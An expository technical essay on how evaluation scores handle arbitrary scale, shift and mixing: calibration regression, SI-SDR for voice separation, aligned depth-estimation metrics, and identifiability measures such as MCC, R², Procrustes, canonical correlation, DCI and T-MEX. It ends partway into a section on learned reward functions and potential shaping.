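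This matters to anyone who wants to read degrees from the code. Haas, in *Measurement re-calibration the right and fair way*, argues for regressing the measurement on the truth and then inverting the line. In a simulation with 2,000 observations, the measurement rose by 0.702 per unit of the truth, which inverts to a correction factor of 1.425. Regressing the truth on the measurement gave a factor of 1.166. Both corrections work well at the average true value of 9, but the second turns a true value of 15 into about 13.9 on average. If the quantity is a medical reading, this error is largest for the people with the most abnormal values.

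Inverting gives a slightly larger mean squared error, which Haas accepts. For the electricity network the increase is small, with a scale of 10 giving an error of 0.894 °C instead of 0.887 °C. Standardisation, which matches the two standard deviations, amounts to a scale of 9.92, between the other two scales.

### Noise in the reference variable

Haas assumes that the truth contains no noise, but thermometer readings contain errors. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C and are unrelated to both the true temperature and the code. The recorded temperatures then have a variance of 50 + 4 = 54, of which 50 comes from the true temperature. The covariance with the code stays the same on average, so we expect r² to be multiplied by 50/54 = 0.926. A perfect code would score 0.926, and the network's score would fall from 0.984 to 0.911. The thermometer's errors would therefore raise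 the network's normalised error from 0.016 to 0.089.

The noise changes only one of the two slopes. Predicting temperature from the code still gives a slope of 9.84, because neither the covariance nor the variance of the codes has changed. Predicting the code from temperature gives 0.093 instead of 0.1, because noise in the explanatory variable flattens a regression line, an effect called attenuation.

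We can correct the score by placing two thermometers of the same quality side by side. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their readings estimates the factor of 0.926, and dividing the observed r² by that factor gives the score against the true temperature. The correction fails if the network has learned the thermometer's errors, as it might if its training data came from the same instrument.

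### Separating voices

Audio engineers rely on the same fit, though they report it in decibels. A program that isolates one voice from a recording returns a waveform of arbitrary loudness. To score it, Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, recommend the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR. It multiplies the true waveform s by the factor α that brings it closest to the estimate ŝ, and compares the energy of the scaled waveform with the energy of what is left over:

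SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ (‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖²).

For signals with mean zero, the scaled waveform accounts for r² of the estimate's energy and the remainder for 1 − r², so their ratio in decibels is 10 log₁₀ (r²/(1 − r²)). The electricity network would score 10 log₁₀ (0.984/0.016), or about 18 decibels. Equal amounts of signal and distortion give 0 decibels, and an r² of 0.99 gives about 20. *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) describes maximising SI-SDR as equivalent to maximising the correlation. Strictly, it is equivalent to maximising the squared correlation, since inverting the waveform leaves the score unchanged.

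Without rescaling, a program can improve its score by lowering the volume of its output, and fitting the true voice to the estimate prevents this. Le Roux and colleagues give the example of a recording with equal amounts of uncorrelated speech and noise, which has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels. Halving the volume of the whole recording raises the ratio to 3 decibels, although a listener would hear the same mixture. Fitting the estimate to the true voice by least squares makes the same kind of adjustment automatically, giving a ratio of 1/(1 − r²), which can never fall below 0 decibels. Fitting the true voice to the estimate gives 0 decibels at either volume.

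An older, widely used measure allowed far more than a change of volume. It adjusted the true voice with a filter of 512 coefficients before comparing it with the estimate. If a program deleted whole frequency bands, the filter would delete them from the true voice too. Le Roux and colleagues searched for a filter that would damage a speech recording as much as possible. The one they found removed all but a couple of narrow bands, and the filtered recording scored −4.7 decibels on SI-SDR but 11.6 on the older measure.

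Noise in the reference limits SI-SDR the same way it limits r². Jepsen, Christensen and Jensen (2025), in *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio*, studied a standard benchmark whose supposedly clean voices contain background noise. They proved that, provided the noise is uncorrelated with the voice, a program that recovered the voice perfectly would score only the signal-to-noise ratio of the reference recording. If the speech in that recording has 100 times the energy of the noise, the limit is 20 decibels. To score higher, a program has to reproduce the noise as well. Many programs are also trained on this score, so their training rewards reproducing the noise.

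### Depth from a single photograph

In depth estimation, fitting a scale and a shift is routine. Ranftl and colleagues trained their model, MiDaS, partly on 3D films. A film's left and right images give each point's disparity, which is related to the reciprocal of its depth. But the distance between the two cameras is unknown, and editors may shift the images sideways, so the disparities have an arbitrary scale and zero. One version of the training objective therefore scaled and shifted the model's output to fit each image's disparities by least squares. In testing, Ranftl and colleagues also aligned the scale and shift before measuring errors, even where lasers had recorded the depth in metres.

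Current models still follow this practice. *MoGe-2* (2025) fits its predictions to each image separately, in several versions, some with a scale alone and others with a scale and a shift. Most of these minimise absolute errors divided by the true depth, so that distant objects don't dominate the fit. *DepthMaster* (2026) uses the same protocol, but scores depth in metres without alignment. A recent review, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), aligns every model it compares, including those designed to predict depth in metres, so its ranking reflects only the distribution of depths within a scene.

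Such a ranking can miss a serious fault. In *Depth Pro 2*, Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their model only on square crops of images and tested it on street scenes with a wider format. The share of depths within a factor of 1.25 of the truth fell by 46.6 percentage points, from 91.1%. After alignment it fell by only 1.1 points, from 92.8%, because the model still captured the shape of the streets but no longer predicted distances in metres accurately.

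A shift can also distort the shape. Suppose a camera is in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, and a model predicts every depth 1 m too large. Each point stays in the same direction from the camera, so its sideways distance grows by the same factor as its depth. The predicted walls are 4 m apart where the true depth is 1 m, and 2.5 m apart where it is 4 m. The parallel walls now converge with distance, but the prediction would still get a perfect score after an affine fit of depth. In *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge depth maps of synthetic scenes with various distortions. People noticed affine changes that do not affect the aligned scores.

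Whether the fit is done in depth or disparity changes which errors it removes. Depths of 1, 2 and 4 m correspond to disparities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding 0.25 to each disparity gives depths of 0.8, 1.33 and 2 m. A fit in disparity removes this error. A fit in depth cannot, because scaling and shifting the depths preserves the ratio of the second gap to the first, which has changed from 2 to 1.25. *ReDepth Anything* (2025) found that the choice affected its comparison of models, and recommends aligning all of them in the same space. In simulations, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *BenchDepth*, found that fitting in disparity made scores more robust to small errors than fitting in depth, but more sensitive to large ones. They also object that least squares favours smooth depth maps, since a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place produces a few very large errors that distort the whole fit.

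Li and colleagues propose dropping alignment and instead measuring how much a model's depth maps help with five other tasks, such as filling the gaps between sparse distance measurements. Of the eight models they tested, those that predict disparity with an arbitrary scale and shift did best overall. This is less surprising given that in several of these tasks a second network trains on the depth maps and can learn the conversion, just as the next layer of the electricity network can compensate for a change of units. A robot that needs distances in metres immediately has no second network to convert them. *Depth2Pose* (2026) scores depth models by how accurately their output helps to recover the camera's position, and found that this accuracy was less closely linked to the usual depth scores when it treated depth as affine-invariant.

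### One fit for everything or one for each item

Every additional fit gives the prediction two more free numbers. Suppose the electricity network covers two cities and produces these codes on three days.

| | Oslo | | | Cairo | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Code | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Fitting each city separately gives a perfect match, with a scale of 10 in both cities and a shift of 0 in Oslo and 20 in Cairo. A single fit for both cities has a scale of 10 and a shift of 10, so it predicts 10, 15 and 20 °C in each. These predictions are 10 degrees too high every day in Oslo and 10 degrees too low in Cairo, and r² is only 0.14. The code measures how warm a day is for its city but contains no information about Cairo being warmer than Oslo. In the separate fits, that information came from the thermometer readings.

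Depth predictions for video can score much better when each frame gets its own scale and shift than when the whole sequence shares one pair. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Streaming Video Geometry via Dynamic Feature Normalization*, scored one set of predictions for a video both ways. With a shared fit, 62.5% of the predicted depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 99.8% with a fit per frame. *StereoDiff* (2025) reports a similar gap for another model, whose average relative error was 0.082 with a shared fit and 0.034 with a fit per frame.

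Lyu and colleagues take the gap to mean that each frame has nearly the right shape and that most of the error comes from a scale and shift that drift from frame to frame. To find the source of the drift, they took two images and multiplied the means and standard deviations of the model's internal features by factors between 0.5 and 2. The scale needed to match the original output ranged from 0.52 to 14.04 and the shift from −3.18 to 12.25, but the shape of the scene stayed much the same. They then added a small module that steadies these means and standard deviations over time, and trained only that module, which has about 2% of the parameters.

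The objection to separate fits is older than these video models. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) pointed out that rescaling each image "hides unstable scale estimation", and used one scale for the whole test set. It also reported the standard deviation of the best scales for individual images, which is an easy way to show how stable the predicted scale is. *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021) shares one factor among all the cameras at each moment, because separate factors would conceal disagreements between them. *Video Depth Anything* (2025) and *PVDepth* (2026) fit once per video. Hu and colleagues fit per frame to score the shape and per video to measure flicker.

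Fitting each item separately is right when the unit is arbitrary for each item. Two unrelated photographs may need separate fits because one could show a room and the other a doll's house. Consecutive frames of one video show the same room, so there is no reason to let its size change between them. In the electricity network, the same next layer takes the code for both cities as input and can compensate for only one scale and shift, so the comparison should allow only one.

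### Fitting on one part of the data and scoring on another

Even a single fit adapts to chance features of the data it uses. If we fit the electricity network on the days at 10, 20 and 30 °C, the scale is 9.46 and the shift 20. The error is 0.67 °C on those three days but 1.22 °C on the other two. It is therefore better to choose the scale and shift on one part of the data, keep them fixed and measure the error on the rest. Recalculating r² on the second part would refit both numbers, because r² always corresponds to the best line for the data it is calculated on. With a fixed scale and shift, 1 minus the normalised error can be negative, which means that the conversion does worse than predicting the mean of the second part.

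When there are only one or two numbers to fit and plenty of data, fitting them on separate data or on the test data can make a negligible difference. *Calibrating Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) compared a single depth scale taken from training images with one taken from the test images, and the average relative errors were 0.125 and 0.126. Hu and colleagues, who used depth maps to blur the backgrounds of photographs, chose one multiplier for all models on 60 scenes and tested on 220 others.

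How to split the data depends on where the fitted scale and shift are supposed to hold. Splitting video frames at random puts near-duplicates in both the fitting and scoring sets, so each video should go entirely into one set. If the claim is that the code measures temperature in any city, the scale and shift should be fitted on some cities and scored on others. The Oslo fit, with a scale of 10 and a shift of 0, predicts 0, 5 and 10 °C for Cairo, which is 20 degrees too low every day, even though the correlation within Cairo is 1.

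## Comparing several variables at once

With one code and one reference variable, only the scale and shift are unknown. A network that has learned both temperature and humidity may also store them in an unknown order or spread each over several codes. The standard scores differ in how much of this rearrangement they undo before measuring the error.

Suppose that over four days the temperature is 25, 25, 15 and 15 °C and the humidity is 70, 50, 70 and 50%. After standardisation, every value is 1 or −1, and the two variables are uncorrelated. The network's codes are these standardised variables rotated by 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6).

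| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature T | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Humidity H | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Code 1 = 0.8T + 0.6H | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Code 2 = 0.8H − 0.6T | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The codes also have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Together they contain all the information about temperature and humidity, but neither code alone gives the temperature.

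### Pairing each variable with one code

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) suits a theory that determines the codes except for their order, scale and shift. To calculate it, we compute the absolute correlation between every variable and every code, choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, and average the correlations over the pairs. For example, code 1 might have an absolute correlation of 0.8 with temperature and 0.6 with humidity, while code 2 has 0.6 with temperature and 0.8 with humidity. Pairing code 1 with temperature and code 2 with humidity gives a total of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the other pairing, so the MCC is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8.

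Pairing the most strongly correlated code and variable first, then the best of what remains, can miss the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose one code has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with temperature and humidity, and the other has 0.8 and 0.1. Starting with the 0.9 leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the opposite pairing gives 1.6. The best pairing for ten variables can be found without trying all 3.6 million possibilities. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which introduced a method for learning identifiable representations, treats the choice as a linear assignment problem. Williams, Kunz and colleagues point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the time needed to solve such a problem grows only with the cube of the number of codes.

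The MCC penalises mixing mildly. Rotating two uncorrelated variables cannot bring it below 0.71, the value at 45 degrees, so a score of 0.8 is near the bottom of the range for such a rotation. With sixteen variables, each spread evenly over sixteen codes, the MCC can fall to 0.25.

If the theory allows an unknown invertible function of each variable, Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks, can replace Pearson's. Cubing the temperatures doesn't change their ranks, so the Spearman score stays at 1. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a result of this kind and found almost identical Pearson and Spearman scores in its experiments, which suggests that its codes were close to linear in the variables. Neither correlation works for a function that falls and then rises. *ICE-BeeM* illustrates the pairing step with the codes x₂² and x₁²,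 which it describes as perfectly correlated with x₁ and x₂ once the order is right. But if x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with its own square is 0, and changing the pairing won't raise the score.

### Regression on all the codes

For an affine ambiguity, the usual score is the R² of a linear regression that predicts each variable from all the codes, averaged over the variables. In the example the regression finds

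T = 0.8 × code 1 − 0.6 × code 2 and H = 0.6 × code 1 + 0.8 × code 2.

On day 1, for instance, the first formula gives 1.12 − 0.12 = 1. Both fits are exact, so R² is 1. It would stay 1 after any invertible affine change to the codes, because refitting the regression would compensate for the change.

An MCC and an R² are on different scales. If only one code is useful for predicting a variable, and its correlation with that variable is 0.8, the variable contributes 0.8 to the MCC but 0.64 to the average R². The square root of R², the multiple correlation R, is easier to compare with the MCC. For each variable, R is at least as large as the correlation with any single code, so the average R is never below the MCC. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) gives the ordering as MCC ≤ R ≤ R², but the last inequality is the wrong way round,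 since squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

With a single code, r² is the same in both directions, but with several codes the direction matters. Suppose the network has a third code for wind speed, which is unrelated to temperature and humidity. The codes still predict temperature and humidity perfectly, but temperature and humidity predict only two of the three codes, so the average R² in that direction is 2/3. Williams and colleagues count this asymmetry against R² because they want a distance between networks. The asymmetry is convenient for a comparison with known variables, since a network may encode more than the variables that were measured.

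### Rotating one set of points onto the other

Regression is too lenient when the theory leaves only a rotation undetermined, because it also undoes stretching. *Procrustes alignment* undoes a rotation, a shift and one common scale. Cerioli and Cerioli (2026), in *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks*, use it for a model that gives every neuron in a fly's brain, or every airport in a flight network, a position in a hidden space. The hidden positions affect the connections only through the distances between them, so rotating or reflecting them all together changes nothing. To test the model on simulated networks with known positions, they align the estimated positions with the true ones.

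1. Subtract the mean from every code and every variable.
2. Compute the matrix M whose entries are the sums of products of each code with each variable.
3. Find the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers, the singular values.
4. Rotate the codes by R = UVᵀ.
5. Multiply them by the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of the squared codes.

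Step 4 keeps the two rotations in M and drops the stretching. This minimizes the squared distance between the rotated codes and the variables. When that distance is expanded, the only term that depends on R is −2 times the scale times the trace of RᵀM, so the best R maximizes the trace. The trace equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀRᵀU. Since that matrix is also a rotation, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when all the diagonal entries are 1, which is the case when R = UVᵀ.

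For the four days, M divided by the number of days has the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). This matrix is already a rotation, so both singular values are 1. Applying it to the codes gives temperature and humidity exactly, and the best scale is 1.

Now suppose the codes are T and (T + H)/√2. Each has variance 1, but their correlation is 0.71, so no rotation can turn them into T and H. The best alignment leaves an error of 15% of the variables' total variance, although a regression recovers both variables exactly. This error is real if the theory guarantees recovery up to a rotation, but it is an artefact of the measure if the theory guarantees recovery only up to an affine map.

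### Canonical correlation

*Canonical correlation analysis* removes an affine ambiguity on both sides, so it treats codes and variables alike. It starts with whitening, which extends standardisation to several variables. We subtract the means and multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. After whitening both sets, we compute the matrix of correlations between them. Its singular values are the canonical correlations. The first is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the codes and a weighted sum of the variables. The second is the highest possible for sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

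Whitening turns the codes T and (T + H)/√2 into a rotation of T and H. Rotations don't change the singular values, so both canonical correlations are 1, as they are for the original rotated codes. Williams and colleagues show that the arccosine of the average canonical correlation is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

If the reference variables are uncorrelated, the average R² equals the average squared canonical correlation. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For example, suppose the readings of two nearby thermometers have a correlation of 0.99, and a network has one code for their sum and another that is pure noise. The sum predicts each reading with an R² of 0.995. The squared canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with an average of only 0.5, because whitening gives the small difference between the readings as much weight as their sum. R² therefore suits someone who wants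 to know the temperature, but not someone who needs that difference to tell which thermometer is in the shade.

Canonical correlation can also serve as a first step. *ICE-BeeM* and *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) use it to undo a linear mixture before computing a score called the weak MCC. The strong MCC omits this step. For the rotated codes, the weak MCC is 1 and the strong MCC is 0.8. *ICE-BeeM* fits the linear map and the pairing on one half of the test images and computes the score on the other half.

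### How many variables each code serves

The *DCI* scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) use a regression's weights as well as its accuracy. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines them using a probe, a small model that predicts each variable from all the codes. The probe gives every code an importance for every variable, scaled so that the importances for one variable add up to 1. With a linear probe and standardised codes, the importance can be the absolute regression weight. The weights for temperature, 0.8 and 0.6, become 0.57 and 0.43 after scaling.

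Disentanglement measures how concentrated each code's importance is. Code 1 has an importance of 0.57 for temperature and 0.43 for humidity. If Pⱼ is the share of a code's total importance that goes to variable j, and there are K variables, the code's score is

D = 1 + Σⱼ Pⱼ log_K Pⱼ.

A code's disentanglement score is 1 if the code helps to predict only one variable, and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. Codes 1 and 2 both score 0.01. The overall disentanglement score is an average over codes, weighted by each code's total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each variable to measure how many codes are needed to predict it. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

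The table gives every score for both sets of codes. A perfect match scores 0 on Procrustes alignment and 1 on the other measures.

| Measure | Changes to the codes that it ignores | Rotated codes | Codes T and (T + H)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Order, scale and shift of each code | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| DCI disentanglement | Order, scale and shift of each code | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes error | Rotation, common scale, shift | 0 | 0.15 |
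| Average R² | Any invertible affine map | 1 | 1 |
| Average canonical correlation | Any invertible affine map | 1 | 1 |

MCC and disentanglement are meant for the same class of ambiguity, but the rotated codes score 0.80 on MCC and 0.01 on disentanglement. The disentanglement score also depends on details of the probe. Using squared weights as importances would raise it from 0.01 to 0.06. Eastwood and colleagues tested two representations of photographs of a robot arm: the raw pixels and the codes of a β-VAE, a network trained to separate the underlying variables. With a small neural network as the probe, the pixels scored 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the pixels scored 0.84 and the β-VAE 0.39. Few people would accept the second ranking, which implies that raw pixels separate the variables better than a network trained to do so.

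Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are as many codes as variables and all three DCI scores from a linear probe are 1, then the standardised codes are the standardised variables up to order and sign.

### Correlated variables

Trained networks are a poor test of these measures, because a low score may reflect a flaw in the network rather than in the measure. Joshi and colleagues therefore drew the reference variables at random and computed the codes from them by a formula instead of training a network, so they knew which ambiguity the codes had. Most runs used 5 variables and 1,000 samples, with results averaged over five repetitions. Three tests concern correlated variables, dropped variables and extra dimensions, and a fourth uses codes that are pure noise.

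In the first test they kept the formula for the codes fixed and changed only the correlation between the variables. A small case shows what happens to the MCC. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ have variance 1, let ρ be the correlation between z₂ and z₃, and let z₁ be uncorrelated with both. The codes are z₁ itself and the two mixtures

z₂ + 0.5z₃ and 0.5z₂ + z₃.

The covariance of z₂ with the first mixture is 1 + 0.5ρ. The variance of the mixture is 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5ρ = 1.25 + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

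r = (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ),

and by symmetry z₃ has the same correlation with the second mixture. Swapping the two mixtures would give lower correlations, so this is the best pairing. Since z₁ contributes 1, the MCC is (1 + 2r)/3.

| ρ | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.953 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.993 |

The mixing is the same in every column. At a correlation of 0.9, z₃ is nearly a copy of z₂, so adding half of it hardly changes the pattern, and the MCC is close to its value for perfectly separated codes. Strong negative correlations also raise the MCC, because the mixture is then close to a scaled-down copy of z₂. In the simulations, the gap between mixed and separated codes shrank as the correlation grew, and the bias worsened with more variables.

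Disentanglement errs in the opposite direction. It separated mixed from unmixed codes better than the MCC did, but with ten variables it fell close to zero for almost any mixture, so a slight mixture looked like a complete failure to learn. Of the three, only R² passed this test, because an invertible mixture can be undone exactly regardless of the correlation.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger criticism that the MCC gives a perfect 1 to any linear mixture of this kind. The formula contradicts this, since r reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation. However, experimental noise can easily hide the difference between 0.993 and 1.

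The problem is most serious in causal representation learning, which tries to recover variables that influence one another and are therefore usually correlated. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for papers on this subject and on nonlinear ICA. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Several others reported only their training objective or qualitative results. The MCC was used in 61% of the nonlinear ICA papers and 29% of the causal representation learning papers.

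### Dropped variables

In the second test, the codes were perfect copies of some of the variables and the rest were missing. The MCC stayed at 1 even when only one of ten variables was left, because the average covered only the matched pairs. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the number of reference variables, which counts each missing variable as 0, would give 0.1. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring equal numbers of codes and variables, but anyone who applies a standard program to a smaller representation should check whether it divides by the number of pairs or the number of variables.

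When the variables were independent, R² fell in proportion to the number dropped, as expected. It fell more slowly with correlated variables because the remaining codes partly predict the missing variables.

Joshi and colleagues give two conflicting results for disentanglement. They prove that with unlimited data the score stays at 1, because a missing variable has no importance for any code and drops out of the weighted average. In one simulation, however, the score declined steadily as more variables went missing. The scaling of the importances may explain the conflict. The proof uses raw importances, whereas Eastwood and colleagues make them add up to 1 for every variable, including those the probe cannot predict. If a single code is left, it then has an importance of 1 for all ten variables, so its disentanglement is 0. With raw importances, which are also a reasonable choice, the same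 code would score 1.

Dropping a variable loses no information if the others determine it. Joshi and colleagues made one variable the cube of another and left the cube out of the codes. R² and disentanglement stayed near 1, which is correct, since a probe can compute the cube. But when the missing variable depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell as if information had been lost. The MCC stayed at 1 in both cases, as it does whatever is missing. A linear probe misses the joint relation because the product of two independent variables with mean zero is uncorrelated with either one, so a regression on the two gives an R² of 0. The nonlinear probe missed the relation as well.

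### Extra dimensions

Networks usually have many more codes than there are reference variables, so the third test added codes without adding information. All the scores stayed stable when the extra codes were scaled copies of existing ones, but other kinds of extra codes distorted at least one score.

When all the codes were linear mixtures of the variables, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as variables to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though the codes were no less mixed. This is probably because a few of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single variable, and a probe that relies on those few gives them most of the importance. The same effect may have raised the score for raw pixels in the robot-arm experiment, since an image has thousands of pixels.

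One-to-one matching fails when several codes jointly represent one variable. For example, wind directions of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, and a network can represent this by storing the sine and cosine of the angle. Together they determine the direction. But if all directions are equally likely and the angle is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, its absolute correlation is only 0.78 with its sine and 0 with its cosine. The MCC can use only one of the two codes, so this variable scores 0.78. Linear regression on both codes does no better, with an R² of 0.61, because the angle is not a weighted sum of its sine and cosine.

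In the simulations of Joshi and colleagues, the MCC for such codes was about 0.85 with two codes per variable and about 0.65 with ten. Disentanglement stayed near 1, since each code encoded only one variable and the nonlinear probe could combine the codes. For wind direction, another remedy is to keep the same score and use the sine and cosine of the measured angle as the reference variables, but this works only if someone has guessed how the network stores the quantity.

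R² collapsed in Joshi and colleagues' test when the codes included curved versions of single variables and nonlinear combinations of several, although they at one point describe it as robust to extra dimensions. They recommend reporting several scores for representations with more codes than variables, and comparing those scores with those of a representation that has no extra codes.

### Choosing a score to fit the theorem

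Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated variables. One objection is that R² passed the correlation test only because it ignores mixing. R² is 1 for the mixtures z₂ + 0.5z₃ and 0.5z₂ + z₃, as it is for z₂ and z₃ themselves, so it cannot show that a method failed to separate the two variables.

Whether a low MCC matters depends on what the theorem guarantees. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, relates two models only by an invertible linear map, so a low MCC between them doesn't contradict it. R² or canonical correlation is the right test there. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* reports the MCC where it proves that each variable is recovered separately, and R² after alignment where it proves only that a group of variables is recovered jointly.

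A theorem that guarantees separate codes for correlated variables is hard to test, because R² cannot test for separation and the MCC is biased upwards. One can measure the bias by deliberately mixing the true variables and computing the MCC of the mixture on the same data. In the three-variable example with a correlation of 0.9, such a mixture scores 0.993, so only a score between 0.993 and 1 would be evidence of separation.

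Mixing is harmless for some uses. Eastwood and colleagues tested 30 representations of the robot-arm images on 14 simple prediction tasks. They also computed a fourth score, explicitness, which is high if a probe needs little complexity to reach its best accuracy. When linear models did the tasks, average performance had a correlation of 0.96 with explicitness and a much weaker one with disentanglement and completeness. The MCC matters to someone who wants to read the temperature from a single code, but it matters little to someone who plans to train a linear model on top of the network, because that model can undo linear mixing.

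### Holding the other variables fixed

The MCC can be misleading when z₂ and z₃ are correlated, because a code that contains only one of them also correlates with the other. A better test checks whether a code still depends on z₃ when z₂ is held fixed. Yao and colleagues used this idea to build the *test-based measurement exclusivity* score, or T-MEX.

T-MEX uses a statistical test to check whether each code is independent of each variable, given all the other variables. The results are compared with a table of which codes should depend on which variables according to the theory. The score is the number of entries that differ, so a perfect score is 0. Each of the rotated codes at the start of this section depends on both temperature and humidity. If each code should depend on only one variable according to the theory, two of the four entries would be wrong, and with enough data T-MEX would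 be 2. Even a perfect representation can score slightly above 0 on average, because a test at the 5% level wrongly detects a dependence up to 5% of the time.

Yao and colleagues compared T-MEX with R² in a simulation of causally related variables. The representation was meant to capture only Z₁, which influenced both a treatment and its outcome, so that an analyst could correct for it when estimating the treatment's effect. They used a well-trained model, a poorly trained one, and the well-trained one with Z₂ and Z₃ mixed in. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations.

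| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Mixed on purpose | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

The R² values for Z₂ and Z₃ are misleading as a test for the mixture, because they are lower for the code that contains these variables than for the code that does not. The clean code predicts Z₂ and Z₃ through their correlation with Z₁. T-MEX detected both unwanted variables in every dataset and tracked the error in the estimated treatment effect. In a second experiment, on videos of ants grooming each other, models with a T-MEX of 0 had a smaller average error in the estimated effect than models with a T-MEX of 1.

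T-MEX did less well in the wider tests by Joshi and colleagues. It stayed stable at every correlation for correctly separated codes, but they rate it only a partial success on the correlation test and a failure on dropped variables and extra dimensions. It returned no value for the smallest sample sizes and needed about 500 samples to be reliable. Variables that determine one another are also a problem in principle, because if z₃ is an exact function of z₂, holding z₂ fixed leaves no variation in z₃ to test. None of the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed used T-MEX.

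Counting test results also ignores how strong each dependence is. With enough data, a code that is 99.9% temperature and 0.1% humidity fails the same test as an even mixture. An even mixture may pass if there is little data. Yao and colleagues let the user choose the test and acknowledge that the score's reliability depends on that choice.

If the codes are roughly linear in the variables, regressing each code on all the variables estimates how much each variable contributes. For a code equal to z₂ + 0.5z₃, the coefficients are 1 and 0.5 at any correlation between z₂ and z₃ below 1. When the codes are noisy, correlation makes the coefficients harder to estimate, but at a correlation of 0.9 the standard errors are only 2.3 times as large as for uncorrelated variables, so about five times as many samples would give the same precision.

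## Learned reward functions: distances that bound behaviour

A *reward function* gives a number to each step an agent takes, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so researchers train a model to predict it from human judgements or demonstrations. The learned reward also has an arbitrary unit, but unlike the temperature code it has a single known use, training agents. We can therefore ask how much worse an agent does when it pursues the learned reward instead of the true one.

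R(s, a, s′) is the reward when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the return, under the true reward, that an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one.

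Suppose a heating controller runs a house that is either cold or warm. It receives a reward of 1 for every hour that ends with the house warm and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. Keeping the house warm gives a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and leaving it cold gives 0. A controller trained on a learned reward that favoured a cold house would leave it cold, so its regret would be 2.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

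Multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every return by 3, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying by −1 reverses the ranking. A change of sign was harmless in the electricity network because the next layer could use a negative weight. An algorithm that maximises reward does not correct for the sign, so the scale must be positive.

Rewards can also change in a way that has no counterpart for the temperature code. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over T steps the discounted additions are

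γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows. The other term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose.

In the house, let the potential be 0 for cold and 4 for warm.

| | Cold to cold | Cold to warm | Warm to cold | Warm to warm |
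|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaping | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

Shaping does not make a cold house preferable, even though the shaped reward is 0 for staying cold and −1 for staying warm. Heating a cold house and keeping it warm still returns 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2, and leaving it cold still returns 0. If the house starts warm, shaping lowers the return of every policy by 4.

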